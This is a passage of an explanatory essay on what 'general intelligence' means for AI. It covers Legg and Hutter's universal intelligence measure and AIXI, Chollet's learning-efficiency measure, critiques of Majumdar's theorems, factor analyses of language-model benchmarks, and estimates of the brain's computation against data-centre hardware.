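The objection that finite resources can't cover everything computable is separate from the theorem, although Goldfeder and colleagues present it as another way of putting the theorem. The objection is weaker than it looks because tasks can share skills. For example, a person who has learned to read doesn't have to relearn the skill for each new book.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

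If performance depends on which problems are likely, a definition of general intelligence has to say how much each problem counts. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, did this with a single formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward. The sum runs over every computable environment whose total reward never exceeds 1.
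- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen computer, the reference machine.
- Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. Legg and Hutter based this on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Their example is a test question in which people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everyone answers 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits and gives 58 as the next number.

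Suppose there were only three environments. In one, an agent earns reward by finding which of two buttons pays. In another it must alternate between the buttons, and in the third it must win at chess. The agents are a chess program that presses buttons at random and a simple learner that can't play chess. The complexities here are made up, and far smaller than real ones would be:

| Environment | K | Weight | Chess program's reward | Learner's reward |
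|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the paying button | 3 | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Alternate buttons | 4 | 1/16 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Win at chess | 10 | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 |
| **Universal intelligence** | | | **0.095** | **0.163** |

The learner scores higher, although it plays chess very badly. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a very simple program that keeps statistics on which actions earn rewards.

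The measure has nearly everything Pinker asked for. It includes goals, in the form of rewards from outside the agent, and scores behaviour by how well it serves those goals in a particular environment. It also requires no special faculty of intelligence inside the machine.

Its most debatable part is the preference for simplicity. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, defend this preference as a bias towards structure in general, not towards any particular kind of structured problem, and show that some methods are better than others under it. Wolpert accepts the mathematics but replies that the preference merely assumes one set of probabilities. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

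### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

Hutter had already described the agent that maximises this measure. He called it AIXI, combining "AI" with the Greek letter ξ (xi). At each step it would do the following:

1. Take every computable environment, and weight it by its simplicity and by how well it predicted what has happened so far.
2. For every possible plan, work out the expected future reward in each of those environments.
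3. Average the results using the weights, and take the first action of the best plan.
4. Observe what happens, and start again.

No computer can run this procedure, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. To find the shortest program for a string, a computer could try all programs in order of length. But when it found one that worked, some shorter programs would still be running, and Turing proved that no method can always tell whether a program will finish. The computer could keep finding shorter programs without knowing whether it had reached the shortest. Legg and Hutter add that even if complexity were computable, the planning would be hopelessly slow.

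The measure itself has the same defect. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes it as only asymptotically computable. Estimates can approach the true value but never determine it conclusively, which makes the measure difficult to turn into a practical test.

Computable agents can still come as close to AIXI's score as anyone likes, as Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. An agent could store what AIXI would do in every situation it might meet up to some chosen step, though the table would be absurdly large. Rewards after that step would barely affect the score, because their version of the measure gives later rewards very little weight.

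AIXI would also do a job badly at first, because it starts with no knowledge of our world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) remarks that nobody would want to ride in a car AIXI was driving. Legg and Hutter wondered whether even people would score well on their measure, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory information. A machine could therefore achieve universal intelligence without human breadth, or the reverse.

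### How much depends on the reference machine

A program's length depends on the computer that runs it, as Legg and Hutter knew. Any general-purpose computer can simulate another using a translation program of fixed length, so switching computers changes every complexity by at most a constant. But ten extra bits divide an environment's weight by about a thousand. On a reference machine with chess built in, winning at chess might take 1 bit, and the button games 11 and 12. The chess program in the example would then score about 0.5 and the learner about 0.0006.

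Leike and Hutter proved that there is almost no limit to this effect. For any computable agent, including one that does nothing, some reference machine gives it nearly the highest possible score. Other machines give AIXI a very low score. For example, there is an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to no reward ever again, while any other first action leads to full reward forever. A reference machine that describes this environment in very few bits gives it nearly all the weight, so AIXI scores close to 0 and many simpler agents score close to 1. The same method works against any agent whose first action is predictable.

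Building AIXI itself on a bad machine can be just as damaging. Leike and Hutter choose any policy they like, such as always pressing the left button, and design a machine that gives high weight to an environment where departing from that policy ends all reward. AIXI then follows the policy as long as it expects even a small reward from doing so. It never tries anything else, so it never discovers that departing from the policy wouldn't end all reward. Prediction doesn't have this problem, because a forecaster with a strange theory of the weather still sees tomorrow's weather, whatever they predicted, and can correct the theory.

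Leike and Hutter call these reference machines unnatural, but excluding them is difficult. In 2010 the physicist Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by considering how easily machines can imitate one another, but the probabilities he needed do not exist. Another idea is to allow only machines with short translations to and from some standard machine, but someone then has to choose the standard. Short translations don't guarantee good behaviour either. A machine could make AIXI stick to a policy until its expected future reward fell below a thousandth of the maximum, and still need only about ten extra bits to run ordinary programs.

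The result doesn't show that sensible reference machines would disagree much. Legg and Hutter found that their ranking of simple agents was not very sensitive to natural choices of machine, and they expected the choice to matter little for highly intelligent agents. But nobody has proved this or said exactly what "natural" means. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence, one that depends on the choice of machine.

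### Chollet's measure of learning efficiency

In 2019, François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC puzzles, proposed a different measure, based on how efficiently a system learns new skills. He argued that skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough training data or build it in by hand. If one program masters a new card game after ten rounds and another needs ten million, they may end up equally skilled, but the first has learned far more efficiently. A third program whose developers had written the winning strategy into its code would have learned almost nothing.

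Chollet therefore defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". Leaving out some weights, a system's score for learning a task to a given standard is

generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

averaged over the tasks in the scope. Generalisation difficulty measures how far a good solution goes beyond what the training examples would suggest. Prior knowledge is how much of the solution the system had at the start, and experience is how much relevant information it received while learning.

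Chollet's measure is closer than Legg and Hutter's to what people mean when they call a child bright, but someone still has to choose the scope and decide how much each task is worth. Chollet also measures difficulty, prior knowledge and experience by the lengths of programs. Bennett's *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) therefore treats his measure as a descendant of Legg and Hutter's that also relies on Kolmogorov complexity. This makes it uncomputable and dependent on a reference machine, as theirs is.

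The ARC puzzles are a practical test that doesn't require computing the formula. Their designers try to use only knowledge that nearly everyone has, about objects, counting and simple shapes, so that people and machines start on a more equal footing. But nobody can say exactly how much useful knowledge a model has picked up from its training data, and one family of puzzles is only a sample of the tasks in the scope. This is one reason near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 don't settle whether a system is an AGI.

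Chollet wrote that human intelligence is general only "in a limited sense". Goldfeder and colleagues object to this as they do to Hassabis's definition, but anyone who uses Chollet's formula must state the scope, which makes the limit explicit.

### What "The Relativity of AGI" proves

In January 2026, Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, tried to turn this dependence into a set of theorems. He defines AGI by nine conditions, including breadth, the ability to transfer learning between tasks, and good judgement of one's own chances of success. All nine depend on a family of tasks, a probability for each task, a way of scoring performance and a budget of time and computing power. The breadth condition, for example, is

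P(score ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

for a task drawn at random, where θ is the pass mark and δ is the share of failures that the definition tolerates. If δ is 0.05, the agent must pass at least 95% of the time.

Majumdar's first theorem is that the same agent can count as AGI under one mix of tasks and not under another. To prove it, he compares a mix containing only a task the agent does well with one containing only a task it does badly. The proof is correct, but hardly anyone would call a single task a fair test of generality. The theorem doesn't show that whether an agent counts as AGI would change from one reasonable mix to another.

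He also claims that "arbitrarily small" changes in the mix of tasks can destroy an agent's status as AGI, but his proof needs a change larger than δ, the failure rate the definition allows. If an agent fails 1% of tasks and the definition allows 5%, it keeps its status unless more than 4% of the mix is replaced with tasks it fails. Only an agent already at the limit is as fragile as he says. The proof of a related theorem on robustness fails at its last step, which assumes that 1 is no greater than 1 − δ. That is true only if the definition allows no failures.

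Another theorem is that an agent's worst average score, over all possible mixes of a finite list of tasks, equals its score on its worst task. Majumdar infers that no notion of AGI can be independent of the mix. But a machine that passed every task on the list would pass under every mix, although the choice of tasks would still matter.

His most striking claim is that no computable procedure can certify AGI. Like the "infinite choice barrier" argument, it relies on Rice's theorem, and it could at most rule out a single procedure that correctly judges every possible agent. Examiners don't need such a procedure to judge a particular agent. It's also doubtful that Rice's theorem applies, because it concerns programs that may run forever, whereas these agents have limited budgets. If the list of tasks is finite and each has a time limit, an examiner could in principle run them all and count the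 passes.

For a longer list of tasks, testing a random sample is enough. If an agent fails 10 of 1,000 tasks drawn at random from the stated mix, its true failure rate is almost certainly below 5%. Majumdar proves that no finite set of observations can give the right verdict for every possible mix, but his definition requires a claim of generality to specify the mix. He also concludes that schemes for self-improving AI are ill-posed if they require the system to certify its own generality. Even if that is right, a system could improve by testing each new version on a sample of tasks, as engineers already do.

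### Generality within a stated range

The theorems about unlimited generality therefore don't rule out a limited kind. Anyone can define generality over a stated range by listing the tasks, weighting them, setting a budget and a pass mark, and adding up the scores. Such a definition is as exact as the list, and a machine either meets it or doesn't. Nobody can derive the list from mathematics, so people who want AGI to mean human breadth have to base the list on what humans do.

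If one machine does every task in a range at least as well as another, and does some of them better, it is ahead however the tasks are weighted. No agent has this advantage over another across all computable environments. Leike and Hutter proved this by considering the first situation in which two agents act differently. Some environment leads to that situation, then gives one agent full reward forever and the other nothing. Another environment does the reverse, so neither agent is at least as good as the other in every environment.

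Speed is also relative to a frame of reference, but police officers can measure it because everyone uses the road as the frame. All steadily moving observers even agree on whether something has outrun light. The mathematics of intelligence has no equivalent of the speed of light so far. Legg and Hutter hoped that simplicity would provide one, and nobody has proved that a natural reference machine can't exist. Until someone finds one, calling a machine general without saying over what range has no agreed mathematical meaning.

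## Whether abilities rise together in people and in AI systems

A list of tasks can give "general" an exact meaning, but the tasks might be unrelated. In people, abilities are correlated. The psychologist Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even seemingly unrelated ones, and he attributed this to a single factor, g. If AI systems showed a similar pattern, "general intelligence" would at least describe something measurable.

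### Extracting g from test scores

Suppose a large group of adults took four tests and their scores had the correlations below, which are invented but realistic. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they have no tendency to rise or fall together.

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Block puzzles | Digit memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
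| Arithmetic | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Block puzzles | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Digit memory | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 |

In principal component analysis, psychologists first rescale the scores so that every test has an average of 0 and a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, so the four tests have a total variance of 4. They then find the weighted sum of the four scores that varies most from person to person, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. The best weights here are 0.53, 0.55, 0.47 and 0.44, in the order of the table, and the sum has a variance of 2.41. One number per person therefore captures 2.41/4, or about 60%, of the variation on all four tests. If the tests were unrelated, no weighted sum could capture more than 25%. Factor analysis is similar but leaves out the variation specific to each test.

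When k tests all correlate with one another at r, the first component's share of the variance is

r + (1 − r)/k

With many tests, this comes close to r. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) gives the average correlation between human mental tests as 0.45 to 0.50, and the share of variance that g explains as 40 to 50%. These figures express nearly the same fact, so the second is not extra evidence for a single cause.

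The factor is still useful. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) notes that g predicts educational attainment, job performance and health. Estimates of g from separately designed sets of tests also correlate at more than 0.95, so the tests measure almost the same thing.

But g describes differences between people, not the breadth of any one person's abilities. If everyone had identical abilities, there would be no g, but each person could still cook, argue and do sums. Likewise, a machine could have human breadth even if there were no g factor across machines. Test correlations therefore can't settle LeCun's complaint about the G in AGI. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues borrows its list of abilities from this research, but it requires only that scores be high, not that they be correlated. Ilić and Gignac describe a proposal to use "AGI" for the correlations. By that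 standard, a population of very weak systems could have AGI, which is far from what OpenAI's charter means by the term.

### Why the scores might correlate

Krakauer distinguishes the statistical factor from a single mental capacity that might cause it. Spearman believed in such a capacity and called it mental energy. Others have suggested that the cause is processing speed or a particular network in the brain.

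In 1916 Godfrey Thomson proposed an explanation for why people's test scores correlate that doesn't require a single general ability. Suppose the mind has 1,000 tiny, independent abilities, each test draws on a random 500 of them, and a person's score is the total of those 500. Any two tests will share about 250 abilities, half of what each one uses, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5, which is roughly what psychologists observe.

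Abilities may also help one another grow. A child who reads well learns more words, which makes reading easier, and can then learn arithmetic from a book. Han van der Maas and colleagues showed in 2006 that abilities that start out separate can become correlated in this way. A third explanation is that different tests require some of the same processes, such as controlling attention.

All these explanations fit a table of positive correlations, so the table can't show which is right. If either Thomson or van der Maas is right, Vallor and Pinker can deny that people have a single faculty of general intelligence, but they still have to accept that people who are better at one kind of task tend to be better at others.

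### Extending g beyond the human range

In 2022 the writer Sarah Constantin cited g in an argument against Pinker, who has long defended its statistical validity. As Aaronson relayed her argument, g accounts for much of the variation in people's scores on nearly every intelligence test and correlates with physical traits such as the thickness of the brain's cortex. It may therefore measure something of wider significance, which would still make sense well beyond the highest level anyone has reached.

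Pinker replied that g is irrelevant to AI because it measures differences among humans within a narrow range. He compared it to an overall rating of cars in a consumer magazine. A car with a more powerful engine may well have a better sound system too, but that doesn't explain how an engine works, and imagining a supervehicle doesn't help anyone build one.

Pinker's comparison is fair as a point about mechanisms. But good engines and good sound systems go together largely because both cost money, so the rating partly reflects budgets. A manufacturer with a bigger budget could also build a car that beat every existing one on every item. Pinker thinks g probably measures "neural fitness", including the speed of nerve signals and the amount of brain tissue. Nothing suggests that either has reached a physical limit in humans, so Constantin's extrapolation isn't absurd, although nobody knows how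 much test scores would rise if both increased.

Putting a number on such an extrapolation is harder. IQ scores show how a person ranks among other people, with 15 points for each standard deviation. A score of 200 would belong to about one person in 77 billion, and a score of 1,000 would have no clear meaning. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* also argues that going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100.

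Pinker's best evidence was that if very high IQ scores amounted to superintelligence, it would have existed since the 1970s. A few lines of code could recall strings of digits far better than anyone, and old-fashioned programs could beat people at analogies and other parts of the tests. People with a good memory for digits tend to have other strong mental abilities, but a program's memory for digits didn't indicate that it could do anything else. Constantin's argument therefore works better for an enlarged or sped-up human brain than for a machine that works differently.

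Pinker also asked what the IQ of GPT-3 or AlphaGo is, and said the question made no sense. He was right that a scale made for humans doesn't suit them. But AI models might have a general factor of their own, and researchers soon began to look for one.

### Factor analyses of language models

Studies of AI systems treat each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. An early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), found three factors, which roughly correspond to comprehension, reasoning and predicting text. Ilić and Gignac found one dominant factor, and so did Krakauer. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) also found one dominant factor.

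| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* | 29 | 27 | Three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor explains 66% of variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One factor explains 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | One component explains 90%, or 77% without the trend over time |

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single dimension closely approximates results on 39 benchmarks. "Claudiness", named after Anthropic's Claude models, is a smaller pattern that this dimension doesn't capture. Epoch AI also found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, not far below the 0.79 between those from the same category.

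Abilities rise together more strongly in language models than in people. Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests in language models, and suggest that part of the difference comes from better measurement, since models can answer thousands of questions without getting tired. On their six shortest tests the average fell to 0.63, still above the human figure.

The spread of release dates is one of several other things that could inflate these results. As Epoch AI points out, models released years apart differ on almost any task, so mixing old and new models makes all the tests look related. Krakauer estimated how fast scores on each test had risen, subtracted that trend and repeated the analysis. The main component's share fell from 90% to 77%, so time explains some of the pattern but not most of it.

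Model size has a similar effect. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the general factor and a model's number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.70 between comprehension and the logarithm of size in the 2023 study with three factors. But if making a model larger improves many abilities at once, size is a common cause of them, much as the budget is for cars, and not just a source of error.

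Many models are also closely related. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and kept 591, mainly by removing near-duplicates. Even models from rival companies learn from much of the same internet text, and their developers know which benchmarks will attract attention. Shared training data and a focus on the same benchmarks could both make scores rise together without any common mechanism inside the models.

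The choice of tests matters too. None of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests measured spatial ability, and the three that covered specialised knowledge correlated with one another at 0.98 or more, so they were nearly the same test. *ADELE technical blog* says researchers disagree over the number of factors because sets of benchmarks are narrow and the populations of models change. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard and found that some questions depend on one another in ways that undermine the use of the scores as measurements. They also found that standard reporting practices underestimate how strongly benchmarks are related, so not every flaw exaggerates the general factor.

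### Whether the general factor is declining

Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened as developers have specialised. It explained 92% of the variance in scores on five tests among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among those released in the following six months. He concludes that AI is heading towards a more varied set of abilities, many of which depend on tools such as code interpreters, rather than towards AGI.

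Each of those periods includes only seven models with complete scores, and Krakauer warns that the samples are small. The conclusion about AGI also doesn't follow, because the general factor could shrink even as models became broader. If every model became excellent at everything, scores would bunch near 100% and the remaining differences might come mostly from small specialities.

Krakauer also removed the general factor and found mostly negative correlations among the remaining scores. He takes these as a sign that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. But the factor weights the five tests almost equally, so removing it forces each model's remaining scores to add up to roughly zero. If those remainders vary by similar amounts, their average correlation must be about −0.25, even if they are pure noise. Krakauer's average was −0.24. The groupings among the tests may be more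 informative, since competition mathematics went with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming.

### What general-purpose models could and couldn't do in 2026

These studies mostly cover models from 2025 or earlier, and by late 2026 single models were doing expert work in very different fields. AFP reported that the engineer Carter Church used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, though the network had no active defenders and a set-up error gave some extra access. OpenAI reported that proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of binding to five targets, though specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic worked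 with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

No chess program or translation system in 2022 could do anything like this. But success at these tasks is fairly easy to check. A computer can verify a proof, a laboratory can measure binding, a decoded letter makes sense, and an intruder either gets into the network or doesn't. Developers can reward a model for success on tasks like these, but it's much harder to score how well a model handles a quarrel between colleagues. The list may therefore make the models look more general than they are.

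AI systems still lag far behind people in physical skill. A language model can explain how to fold a shirt, but folding one takes a robot and a controller trained on movement. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) lists manual dexterity and the reliable interpretation of everyday scenes among the things that people do effortlessly and AI systems struggle with. The gap in physical skill matters only for tests and definitions of AGI that include physical work, such as Wozniak's coffee test.

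Learning on the job is a more serious gap because it affects office work too. A new employee who makes a mistake in March can remember the correction in June. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it must rely on notes or a record of earlier conversations. Notes can store facts and instructions well but are a poor substitute for months of practice. A model could therefore do many separate tasks at an expert level and still be worse than an ordinary employee at a job that depends on accumulated experience.

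### Strange intelligence

Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, think people should expect this mixture of strengths and gaps. They reject the idea that AI progresses along a single line from narrow AI to human-level AGI to superintelligence. They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, but think any single score depends on an arbitrary choice of how to weight different goals and environments.

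Chilson and Schwitzgebel call typical human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", meaning only that AI's pattern of abilities is unlike ours. A strange intelligence may far exceed people at one task and fail at another that seems easier. For example, an image classifier may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle, which no person would do. But people fall for optical illusions, and nobody takes this as proof that they lack general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel infer that one ridiculous failure doesn't disprove a machine's general intelligence, and that an excellent IQ score doesn't establish it.

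Haznitrama and colleagues provide some evidence for this view. In one of their tests, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and tries not to open any box needlessly. People mainly struggled to remember which boxes they had tried, and 11 volunteers scored close to the maximum once they could see a record of their moves. The models always had that record, yet several scored near zero on the harder version when it appeared as pictures. GPT-5's score rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when text accompanied the pictures, although the text added no new information about the game's state.

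Haznitrama and colleagues also checked whether the versions of the tests that people found hard were hard for the models too. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro matched the human pattern of difficulty about as closely as people match each other. The other eight models either didn't match the human pattern or reversed it. This supports Chilson and Schwitzgebel for most of the models, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were the top performers, so more capable models may be becoming less strange, at least on these tasks.

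Chilson and Schwitzgebel overstate the case for caution about a single scale when they cite "poor correlations" among human intellectual skills. The average correlation is nearly 0.5, and the figures for language models are higher. But at 0.5, one test score accounts for only a quarter of the variation in another, so a single number leaves out a great deal. Their main point also holds, because the general factor in language models can differ from the one in people. A model that scores high on its factor may lack abilities that a clever person would have.

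### What this means for "better and better gadgets"

Pinker predicted in 2022 that AI would bring only "better and better gadgets". Whether he was right depends on why machine abilities rise together. If they do so only because companies work on many skills at once, Pinker is right about the mechanism. Even a single product with all those skills would still be a set of gadgets, because adding one skill would not improve the others.

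If the same training improves many abilities, including some that nobody had in mind, then the gadgets are not really separate. Church's success is some evidence for this, since probably nobody designed Astra to read Napoleonic ciphers. The box-opening test is evidence against it, because several models could use a rule in text but not in pictures. Comparing finished models can't distinguish shared mechanisms from shared goals, so the best way to decide between the two explanations would be to train models on some skills and measure the effect on others.

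Chilson and Schwitzgebel's account contradicts Pinker's expectation that every goal would need a different machine, but supports his claim, in an essay Aaronson hosted, that human intelligence is "a dubious benchmark for artificial systems". They expect people to keep some advantages for as long as machines work differently from brains, even if the machines become extremely capable across a wide range of tasks. A definition of AGI that requires matching every human ability could therefore remain unmet long after general-purpose models had taken over much of the work Pinker expected separate gadgets to do.

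## How close computers are to the physical limits that matter

Some people who doubt that AGI will arrive think computers have little room left to improve. They may mean that a law of nature prevents further improvement, that engineers don't know how to make better chips, or that nobody can afford enough of them. Only the first could make AGI physically impossible, while the other two affect how feasible it is.

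### The least heat that erasing a bit can produce

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information always gives off at least

E = kT ln 2

of heat, where T is the temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. To see why, imagine storing a bit as a single gas molecule in a box with a partition, where left means 0 and right means 1. Erasing the bit means leaving the molecule on the left whichever side it started on. One way to do this is to remove the partition and push the molecule into the left half with a piston. Halving the volume of a one-molecule gas at a steady temperature takes at least kT ln 2 of work, which leaves the box as heat. No other method can do better. Erasure turns two possible states into one, which lowers the entropy of the box, and the second law of thermodynamics requires at least as large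 an increase elsewhere.

At body temperature, 310 kelvins, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second at that minimum.

Arithmetic on a normal computer erases bits too. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, calculates that 20 watts would allow about 10²¹ arithmetic operations a second on 8-bit numbers, or about 10¹⁹ with today's multiplying circuits, which erase many more bits.

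Real chips are far from this limit. *Largest AI Data Center*, a note on Epoch AI's methods, rates Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, at up to 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. The chip draws about 700 watts, so each operation takes about 3.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules, roughly 175,000 times Landauer's minimum for today's circuits. At the recent rate of improvement reported in Rahman (2024), *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, chips would need about 36 years to close the gap. Engineers will probably meet other obstacles first, because a switch that used barely more than the minimum energy would be slow and would often flip by accident.

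Landauer's principle applies only to erasing information. A computer that kept enough information to run each step backwards could in theory do any calculation while erasing very few bits. Nobody has built a practical computer of this kind, but the possibility means that the minimum energy for erasing a bit doesn't limit how much a machine can compute.

### Estimates of the brain's computation

*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* notes that some people think AGI will never happen because running it would take an extraordinary amount of hardware. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then working for the funder Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of estimating how much hardware a brain-like program would need.

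Carlsmith gave most weight to counting signals between neurons. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, joined by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections called synapses. If each neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, then 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 arithmetic operations per signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, which he thinks would probably also cover learning.

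Another method starts with a job that computers can already do. A program that classifies ten images a second, about as many as people can recognise, needs about 10¹⁰ operations a second. Suppose this job takes up 0.1% of the brain's capacity, and a program would need 100 times as much computation to do it as well as people do. Matching the whole brain would then take about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Carlsmith calls his figures for these two assumptions "very made-up". Applying the same method to the retina, using neural networks that predict its signals, gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ for the whole brain.

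Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to match the brain at every cognitive task, given the right software. He put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ at less than 10%. He warned that the experts he happened to interview may have leaned towards low estimates.

The main criticism of Carlsmith's simple models is that a single neuron may do far more than they allow. In 2021 David Beniaguev and colleagues reported that a neural network needed five to eight layers to accurately imitate a detailed simulation of one neuron from the cortex. Carlsmith had seen an early version of this work and noted that it could imply about 10²¹ operations a second for the whole brain. But a machine only needs to match what brains do, and imitating a neuron in detail may take far more computation than doing the neuron's job. The estimates will stay very uncertain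 until neuroscientists know which details of a neuron matter.

### One data centre against one brain

A single H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, twice Carlsmith's central figure, on the power of 35 brains. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* lists SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, in Memphis, as the largest known AI data centre in November 2026, with the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. That comes to about 3 × 10²¹ operations a second. Its power capacity is about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. How many brains this could match depends almost entirely on which estimate is right:

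| Operations a second to match one brain | Brains that Colossus 2 could match | Power for each |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 300 million | 3 watts |
| 10¹⁵ | 3 million | 320 watts |
| 10¹⁷ | 30,000 | 32 kilowatts |
| 10²¹ | 3 | 320 megawatts |

On the lowest estimate, chips already use less energy than brains. On the highest, matching one person would take as much electricity as a small city uses, so AGI would be possible but prohibitively expensive until chips or programs improved.

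The table assumes that every chip always works at full speed, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, the full version of his report, Carlsmith says he assumed there would be enough memory and fast enough connections, and that these are often what limits a system. He mentions the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, whose brain simulation would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of its synapses. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so his program had to work out the brain's anatomy again at every step.

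Language models have a similar problem. Suppose a model's parameters take up 70 gigabytes. An H100 must read all of them from memory to produce each word for one user, which takes about 21 milliseconds at the chip's top speed of 3.35 terabytes a second. The arithmetic takes only about 0.07 milliseconds, so the chip's arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. Serving a hundred users at once helps a great deal, because the chip can then use each parameter a hundred times per read.

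The table also leaves out the computation used in training. Carlsmith's example is an image classifier that needs about 10¹⁰ operations to label a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. People seem to learn with much less computation. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second, a brain would perform about 10²⁴ in its first 30 years. OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ to train GPT-3 in 2020, and Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs have since grown about 10,000-fold, so the biggest models have had over a thousand times as much computation as a 30-year-old. Yet they still lack some abilities that most people that age have. Either brains compute far more than Carlsmith estimates, or they learn far more from each operation, partly because evolution gave them a head start. If they learn more from each operation, developers need better learning methods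 more than faster chips.

### Dettmers's argument that AGI will not happen

The most detailed hardware argument against AGI is *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, a December 2025 essay by Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI. Dettmers, an expert on making models run with less memory, thinks people in Silicon Valley forget that "computation is physical".

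Dettmers starts with the difficulty of moving data. A processor keeps the data it needs soonest in small memories called caches. Bigger caches use the same technology as the smallest one but are slower because the data has further to travel. Smaller transistors improve arithmetic much faster than they improve data movement, so memory now fills most of a chip. Dettmers says that a chip capable of ten billion billion operations a second would be easy to make but useless, because data could not reach it quickly enough. He also thinks the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is already close to the most physically efficient design for this kind of work.

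He then argues that steady progress in any field needs exponentially growing resources. AI could sustain this growth while the price of a given level of chip performance kept falling, but he says the price stopped falling around 2018. Since then, in his account, manufacturers have relied on improvements they can make only once, such as special circuits for multiplying tables of numbers, faster memory, and storing numbers in 16, then 8, then 4 bits. He expected improvements in connecting chips to run out in 2026 or 2027, leaving "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling".

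Dettmers also requires AGI to do everything people can, including economically useful physical work. He doubts that robots will get there because data about the physical world costs too much to collect, factories already have specialised machines, and the remaining jobs aren't worth automating. But he also calls physical work the largest part of the economy, and much of it, such as building, cleaning and nursing, is economically important and not yet automated. Even if he is right about robots, his conclusion wouldn't apply to definitions of AGI that cover only intellectual work, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues.

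His biological example weakens his case further. He argues that human brains have reached a physical limit, because a pregnant woman couldn't absorb enough energy to feed herself and a baby with a larger brain. Data centres aren't limited by how much energy a mother can absorb, and human brains use only 20 watts.

### Fu's reply that chips are mostly idle

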